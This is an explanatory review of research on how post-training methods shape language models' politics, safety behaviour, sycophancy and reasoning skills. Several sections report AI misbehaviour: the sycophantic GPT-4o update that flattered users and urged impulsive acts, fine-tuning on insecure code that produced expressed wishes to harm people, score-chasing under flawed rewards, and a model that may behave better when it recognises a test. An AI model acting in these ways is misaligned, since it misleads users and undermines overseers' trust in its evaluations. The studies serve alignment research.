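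Liu and colleagues next tried to undo a preference by making 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and training each one further on every mix of opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix made any of them neutral. DPO on a balanced mix changed them little, so a strongly partisan model needed data with a clear majority for the other side to become neutral. On some paths with GRPO, no mix made the most partisan models neutral.

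In both studies, SFT changed opinions easily, while DPO kept them close to those of the starting model. The second round of SFT, which Bhatia and colleagues didn't test, worked just as well on a model that already had strong opinions, so SFT's influence doesn't come only from going first.

Two studies seem to give conflicting results on reinforcement learning. PPO left opinions about immigration almost unchanged in Bhatia and colleagues' study, while GRPO clearly moved them in Liu and colleagues' study. However, the tasks differed. Liu and colleagues' models only had to pick an option, and the options on each question conflicted. Bhatia and colleagues' models wrote whole answers, and their PPO used a learned reward model and a penalty strong enough to keep the model from changing much. Neither study used new human comparisons of political answers, which would be the closest test of RLHF.

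Two models with the same opinions can also differ in how firmly they hold them. The next table covers models that went through two stages and ended up siding with Democrats. It shows how many of their Democratic answers switched to the Republican one under two kinds of pressure:

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt demanding the other answer | Last stage's weight changes scaled down |
|---|---|---|
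| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

A prompt most easily swayed the models that had been neutral after the first stage. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic resisted the prompt, but they lost most of their Democratic answers when the researchers shrank the last stage's changes to the weights. In those models, the last stage's effect could be largely removed, even though it had reversed their politics. The last stage could be SFT, DPO or GRPO, so this weakness isn't specific to preference training.

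Opinions can also spread through data that doesn't mention them. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer common-sense puzzles, exam questions and grade-school maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the politics of the partisan models. SFT data written by a model can therefore pass on that model's preferences, whichever training stage those preferences came from.

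### Safety behaviour in Gemini

Both studies used small models, but there is similar evidence from a leading laboratory. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining with the released versions, which also went through reinforcement learning.

The two sets of models got very similar results on tests covering moral dilemmas for an AI, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. It hadn't expected such similar results, and warns that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

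This is stronger evidence that SFT matters in practice than the opinion studies provide, because the released models had gone through Google's full training. Reinforcement learning may still be able to change safety behaviour, since the later stages may have been aimed at other things or may have reinforced behaviour that SFT had already established.

Developers may still find it hard to see what SFT teaches. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing model-written examples ("rollouts") with an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this may be because a model's answers to ordinary tasks can also pass on its traits.

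### What preference training does to sycophancy

Sycophancy can come from more than one training stage. Base models learn from text in which people flatter each other and agree insincerely, so they can already write that way. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when OLMo 3 7B acquired four traits: sycophancy, evil, rudeness and humour.

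Researchers prompted copies of a model saved during pretraining to write as a character with a given trait and as one without it. They averaged the network's internal activity over each set of texts and took the difference, called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the network's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from the base model still worked on the finished chatbot.

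The later stages changed how strongly the vectors worked. SFT weakened the effect only for rudeness, probably because the example answers were polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell only with DPO, and RLVR then changed them little. This differs from the pattern for opinions, where SFT caused most of the change, but it fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation. The researchers link the drop to preference data that marked harmful content as worse, a kind of contrast that the standard data lacked on immigration. The experiment measured how far the team could push a model towards sycophancy, not how sycophantic it was without that push.

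Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, compared base and post-trained models more directly. They first made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic questions in which a user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The user was always right in these examples, and the model always agreed. Many models then also agreed with users who were wrong.

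Africa and Mani applied consistency training, which uses a model's own outputs to make its behaviour more uniform. This raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 19.8 points on average in Llama 3.1 base models, but changed it by −0.2 points in the post-trained versions. They conclude that RLHF strongly protects a model against this increase. But their comparison can't separate RLHF from the SFT that came before it, and they say the protection may vary between training recipes. They also induced the sycophancy artificially and ran the larger models only once.

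In the same paper, Africa and Mani trained sycophantic models on answers that an outside reward model had picked as best, and sycophancy increased. It didn't increase when they trained each model on its own most likely answers, without any selection. The reward model evidently didn't penalise false agreement enough to remove it. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on whether the reward favours honest correction or pleasant agreement.

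### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that further training can change a model's behaviour for the worse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model did more than flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

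The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's preferences develop over time. A user may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, but their thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

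This was an ordinary product update. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). Users complained about this one within days, which is hard to reconcile with the view that RLHF makes only superficial changes to a model. The model's tone was part of what changed, but encouraging someone to act on an impulse is also a change in advice.

OpenAI compared one post-trained version with another, so the case doesn't measure how much RLHF changes a model in total. It also wasn't a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation by retraining the model without the extra reward. But the explanation is consistent with the smaller experiments. Thumbs-up ratings distinguish agreeable answers from disagreeable ones, so they give reinforcement learning a clear signal about agreeableness.

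### A character learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, makes the most detailed case that a chatbot's character comes mainly from pretraining. It starts from the fact that predicting human text requires predicting people. To continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his former colleague, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to write as a huge range of people, fictional characters and AI systems.

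On this account, post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training makes characters who would plausibly give the example's answer more likely and others less likely. Korbak and colleagues similarly treat the starting model as a prior in their Bayesian interpretation of RLHF.

This could explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code for no reason is more likely to be malicious in general, so the examples are evidence of a malicious character. If the prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change disappears. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names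 led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

Marks and colleagues also cite as evidence other researchers' discovery of a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that tracks how much the model is writing as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The persona vectors from early in OLMo 3's pretraining support the same conclusion.

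The theory is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' results because it leaves open whether the selection happens during SFT or RLHF. Selection can also be a large change. A base model can write as both a careful doctor and an internet troll, and the product is very different depending on which one answers the user.

One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments shows that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts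 events outside the Assistant's control, which shouldn't happen if the model is a neutral simulator of characters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is and describe several possibilities. The network may have no goals of its own and just run the character, as an operating system runs a program. Or post-training may add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to whichever keeps the user engaged, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. In the most worrying version, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They expect longer post-training to leave more room for goals that don't come from any character, but they hadn't noticed the theory getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

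One reader of the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* objected that the theory explains results after the fact and could have explained the opposite results just as well. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would have seemed confirmed even if models trained on such code had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training examples added flaws for no apparent reason, which carelessness doesn't explain well. The critic disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The critic's main request, for surprising predictions made in advance, is fair.

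Another reader asked how the theory would explain GPT-4o. The reader doubted that the pretraining text contained anything as parasitic as some of GPT-4o's conversations with users seemed, and suggested that the model had learned to maximise engagement during post-training. Nobody has settled the question. Flatterers and manipulators are common in fiction, so RLHF could have selected such a character or built something new from parts of several.

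### Text about AI in the pretraining data

If a chatbot's character comes from text, changing the text should change the character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in what they had read about AI. They then asked each base model to choose between two actions in scenarios such as designing its own successor, where one action served the developers' goals and the other served the AI's. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action:

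| Pretraining text | Questions with matching training documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is more convincing because the researchers wrote no documents for those questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

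All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. So post-training didn't remove the difference. But the model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, so the effect of bad examples in pretraining doesn't simply persist.

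This comparison favours pretraining because the extra documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety data in SFT and DPO mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests. Post-training aimed at the same behaviour might have closed more of the gap. The models were also small, the test consisted of two-way choices, and the team trained each model only once.

Researchers disagree about whether such text has to come early. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it only in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was included throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a bigger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, into about a tenth of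 the pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text.

In moral dilemmas, models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while those trained on them only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as ordinary models did. On dilemmas with a risky option, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model that was also trained on five times as much text. Adding the comments at the end was enough to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

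The two studies may disagree because Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in situations like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues' comments expressed general principles that the model had to apply to new cases. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the SFT answers didn't match the character in the comments. They used no preference training after SFT, so their results don't show whether these values would survive RLHF.

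### How easily later training overrides it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to make this kind of training fail in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a trading company in which the model chooses a ship for each voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about one approach, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both approaches gave the same answer.

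The researchers then gave the largest model cases in which the approaches conflicted. If it had been trained on documents about the charter, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents determined the model's behaviour where the fine-tuning had not, as the persona selection model predicts. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%.

The result makes sense because those 164 decisions were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that showed which approach to follow. The other 8,028 fitted both approaches equally well. For the same reason, preference pairs change a model's politics only if the answers disagree. A few informative examples late in training can outweigh a large amount of text that describes how a model should behave.

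Both versions of the model still recalled the charter's rules about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. A questionnaire about values would therefore have missed the change, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that measures a model's character by asking it questions.

Training on text about the charter also helped less with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. It raised compliance with the two rules of this kind from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model.

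The training method also mattered. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When Baines and colleagues let the model reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper ship. They used GRPO on an invented task rather than RLHF, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can weaken a character learned from text, but it does not measure how much ordinary preference training weakens it.

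## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and whether it adds skills

RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, but it can also teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately. The gains can be large. OpenAI's o3 scores far higher than GPT-4o on a broad index of AI capabilities, although the two models were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. RLVR rewards correct answers rather than answers people prefer, so these gains aren't direct evidence of how much RLHF changes a model.

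RLVR changed the debate about post-training partly because developers can run it for a long time, since an exact check is much harder to exploit than a reward model. It also raised scores on tests where a nicer style doesn't help. The RLVR recipe DAPO, for example, raised a Qwen base model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems several times over, whereas GPT-4's post-training had left its exam scores almost unchanged. After results like these, researchers mostly argued about whether the base model could already have solved the same problems, given enough tries.

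### Counting success over many tries

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row, so its pass@100 is about 87%.

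Yue and co-authors (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in this way. The trained models were well ahead on a single try, but at large k the base models caught up and sometimes passed them. The researchers concluded that RLVR mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. *Echo Chamber* (2025) supports this view. It varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns the model had learned from that data.

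A base model can overtake its trained version when both get enough tries. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 95% on 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. The average score on one try rises from 2% to 76%, which makes the trained model far more useful, but pass@100 falls from 87% to 80% because the model no longer solves those 20 problems.

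Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability, because a model given many tries may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. To check for this, Yue and co-authors read a sample of the base models' successful solutions to see whether the reasoning was valid.

Even if RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, raising a success rate from 2% to 95% matters a lot in practice. If the base model gives 100 answers and about two are right, a user can't tell which two without a way to check. Even with a way to check, such as tests for code, the base model needs 50 tries on average for each success, while the trained model needs about one.

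Many jobs also consist of several problems in a row, with no chance to check each answer before moving on. The base model would get five in a row right about once in 300 million tries, while the trained model would do so 77% of the time. The base model can therefore solve every part of a job and still almost never finish the whole job correctly.

### Solutions the starting model didn't find

*ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, challenged the idea that RLVR adds no new skills. The team trained a model for much longer than usual. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. After more than 2,000 training steps, it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every try.

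A model that fails on every try might still succeed if given more tries. After 1,000 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. As the reweighting formula implies, almost any text has some tiny probability under the starting model, so no finite number of tries can establish that a solution was completely new. We can only ask whether the starting model would have found it within a realistic number of tries, and *ProRL* is evidence that long training can add solutions that the starting model would not have found within that number.

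Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because it depends on what the starting model can do. Qu asks how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and whether it can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to do. Three situations follow:

- If the model can do every step and sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning makes those solutions more common.
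- If it can do every step but hardly ever puts them together, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that training turns up a few correct solutions to reward.
- If it can't do some of the steps, reinforcement learning usually has nothing to reward, and the model needs other training first.

On this account, Yue and co-authors were mostly studying models that already produced complete solutions. Yuan and co-authors (2025), by contrast, trained a model on functions f and g separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the two functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

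Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. For example, applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and then applying G gives 53451. Each problem combined two to four operations, including both F and G. The reward came only if every intermediate string and the final answer were right.

Qu prepared several versions of three small models by giving them different supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table shows success on a single try at new problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

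| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models in the second row could carry out F and G almost perfectly, but none of them solved a single test problem before reinforcement learning, even with 64 tries. Two of them learned nothing from it. Gemma did learn because, according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which gave reinforcement learning a few correct answers to reward.

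This is a small-scale example of Foster and colleagues' proof that training can only reinforce an answer it samples. The experiment also shows that a little supervised training can change the outcome. With 300 combined examples, Qwen2.5's success within 64 tries rose from 53% to 97% during reinforcement learning, so the model learned to solve many problems it had previously failed in 64 tries, as well as solving others more reliably.

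Even in this simple setting, it was hard to decide whether a model "has" a skill. Some models were trained on G only within 300 combined examples. They scored almost zero when asked to apply G on its own, yet they used it correctly within some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their single-try success from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu therefore doesn't claim that testing the steps separately predicts more than counting complete solutions does. The experiment also used small models and an artificial task whose steps are known in advance, which is rarely the case for a hard proof.

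Qu also reviews other work that finds the starting model matters. Gandhi and co-authors found that models improved more under reinforcement learning if they already tended to check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards. Further pretraining on text with those habits helped models that lacked them. Bansal and co-authors applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining and found that it raised success both on a single try and within many tries (large k). When SFT came first, reinforcement learning mostly narrowed the output instead.

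### Reinforcement learning after faulty SFT

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, found that bad SFT data hardly mattered in their tests, which used OLMo 2 1B, a small base model, and the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. Bad data might be expected to ruin the outcome if reinforcement learning works with what a model already has.

They first collected the model's own wrong solutions and sorted them into six kinds of mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step. A program then put these mistakes into correct solutions and carried each one through to the final answer. They made one clean training set and 360 corrupted ones, which varied in the kind of mistake, its position, the share of bad examples and whether the final answer matched the working. They trained a model on each set, then applied GRPO with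 the correct answers.

The next table gives accuracy on new problems when the model has two tries and needs only one correct answer:

| Training before reinforcement learning | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Corrupted solutions only | 13.8% | About 60% |
| Eight short sums with wrong answers | | 69.3% |
| None | | 35.0% |

After GRPO, even the model trained on the worst corrupted set scored only 1.8 points below the one trained on the clean set, although it had been more than 43 points behind after SFT. More surprisingly, eight short sums prepared the model for reinforcement learning better than thousands of correct solutions did. Each was a three-line example, such as 655 + 115 = 26, with a question, some working and an answer.

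Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learned the form of a solution from SFT and found the reasoning independently through reinforcement learning. The first half is well supported, since training on wrong sums can teach a model how to lay out a solution but not how to do arithmetic. The second half needs qualifying, because the base model already solved 22% of the problems on a single try, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce from the start. It amplified an ability that came from pretraining, which SFT on wrong answers had hidden but not destroyed.

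The result also seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that SFT largely determined Gemini's safety behaviour and that reinforcement learning changed it little. This is possibly because the maths reward directly penalised what the bad SFT examples had taught, while Gemini's later rewards may have had little bearing on the behaviour tested for safety. What a model learns in SFT may last unless the reward discourages it. The recovery might also be weaker with a learned reward model, which can score a confident wrong solution as correct.

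### RLHF in the recipes of 2026

RLHF now plays a much smaller part in published recipes than it did in InstructGPT. In Interconnects' 2026 conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert, who worked with Timbers on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, says developers have moved on from almost every part of the InstructGPT recipe in four years. They use few human demonstrations, and they still use reward models, but no longer as the main target of reinforcement learning.

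Two Chinese models from early 2026 show the new pattern. GLM-5 was trained with SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Kimi K2.5 was trained with SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together, covering coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks. Neither recipe has a separate stage called RLHF. But training for general use requires scoring answers that no program can check, so it is a natural place for preference-based rewards.

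Several other developers train a group of specialist models and then combine them. Training one model on maths, code and agent tasks together eventually makes it better at some and worse at others, so the developers train a separate teacher for each subject. A single student model then writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher by reducing this quantity at each token:

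KL(student ‖ teacher)

This method uses a KL divergence to pull the student towards a teacher, whereas RLHF uses one to keep a model near its starting point. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the approach with MiMo Flash V2, which had about six teachers, including one for safety. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. If RLHF shaped a teacher, the student can learn a preference from it without training on any human comparisons. This makes it even harder to say how much of the final model comes from RLHF.

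According to Timbers, DPO largely disappeared from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1, and developers put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning instead. Lambert suspects that DPO was most useful for fixing the minor flaws left by SFT on another model's answers, and that a more refined recipe avoids those flaws.

RLHF may have as much effect as before even where it is a smaller part of training. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super went through three rounds of RLVR and one of reinforcement learning on software engineering, and still had a traditional RLHF stage at the end. Timbers says that Nvidia saw "pretty massive gains" from that stage, and he thinks other developers may have dropped RLHF partly because of fashion, without careful tests. He gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it fits with the gains from preference training in Apertus and suggests that long RLVR doesn't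 make RLHF redundant.

### Different abilities after similar pretraining

Successive releases built on the same pretraining offer another way to see what post-training adds. Cursor's Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as its predecessor, and the two OLMoE releases shared most of their pretraining. The best figures for leading models come from a dispute in late 2026 about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

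perplexity = exp(average of −ln p), where p is the probability given to the actual next token

A model that always gave the next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Developers usually quote its logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower values are better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits to how fast they advance. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

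The table shows some of the models in Kaplan's argument. The figures come from two accounts of it, Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different data, so their losses can't be compared with each other.

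| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year on its own index, so if Anthropic's version has a similar scale, this is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 was a larger model that predicted text better than o3 but lacked o3's training in extended reasoning. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. In this comparison, reinforcement learning raised the score more than better pretraining did.

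Some of the 22 points come from using more computing power on each question rather than from new knowledge or skill in the weights. The o-series models use this extra computing power to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning taught them to use it well, but o3 would presumably lose part of its lead if it had to answer at once.

The Claude models show a similar pattern, with a gain of 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025. All three have the same loss, as we would expect if they shared a base model, but this doesn't prove they do, since two separate pretraining runs can reach the same loss.

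We also can't learn much about RLHF from these figures. Kaplan uses "reinforcement learning" for the whole second stage of training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to write code and solve science problems. And GPT-4o had already been through preference training when it scored 127. That score includes whatever RLHF added to the base model, so the difference between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't measure it.

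### How much weight to give pretraining

Pachocki's essay argues that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. He also links particular abilities to particular levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says its groundbreaking results in mathematics came with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But the models that produced those results had also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the lower loss contributed.

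OpenAI's figures suggest that the answer changed over time. Loss fell little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That may understate pretraining's contribution, because better pretraining methods can also let a company reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model.

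Since then, pretraining has improved much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

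However, 机器之心 reports METR's observation that capability scores on the Epoch index showed no comparable acceleration, so a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code, and newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate the recent improvement. Toby Ord, who made the estimates of information per token, has raised this concern.

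Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* avoided some of these problems by measuring perplexity directly on open-weight models. The study covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to predict a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code.

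Roughly half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction. RLVR is an obvious candidate, but that half also includes SFT on answers from stronger models, and perhaps pretraining data that helps with reasoning without lowering the average loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

The timing of progress at the leading companies gives some further support to the view that reinforcement learning adds skills. In a LessWrong comment, nostalgebraist notes that the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Many people credit that later speed-up to AI tools that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic began large-scale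 reinforcement learning for reasoning later. This is an inference from sparse data, and Anthropic's pretraining loss was also falling faster by early 2026.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025), which Qu cites, also gives a theoretical reason why loss is an incomplete guide to what a model can become. It argues that later training depends on how much probability the pretrained model gives to high-quality answers, and that loss alone doesn't determine this. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with solving a hard problem. Two models can have the same loss even if one produces a complete proof once in a hundred tries and the other once in a million. Reinforcement learning would quickly improve the first model but might never improve the second.

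According to Faisal, Kaplan argues that a model's pretraining loss is a fair guide to the least it can do, but not to the most. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He expects that such a limit would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, and that some might move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

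He thinks that would also be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one of them can lead a model to chase scores. Stronger pretraining seems to help with this. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four Claude models that entered post-training together, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest. Kaplan suggests that more capable base models generalise better from alignment training, but he calls the evidence preliminary. The model with the best score was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better.
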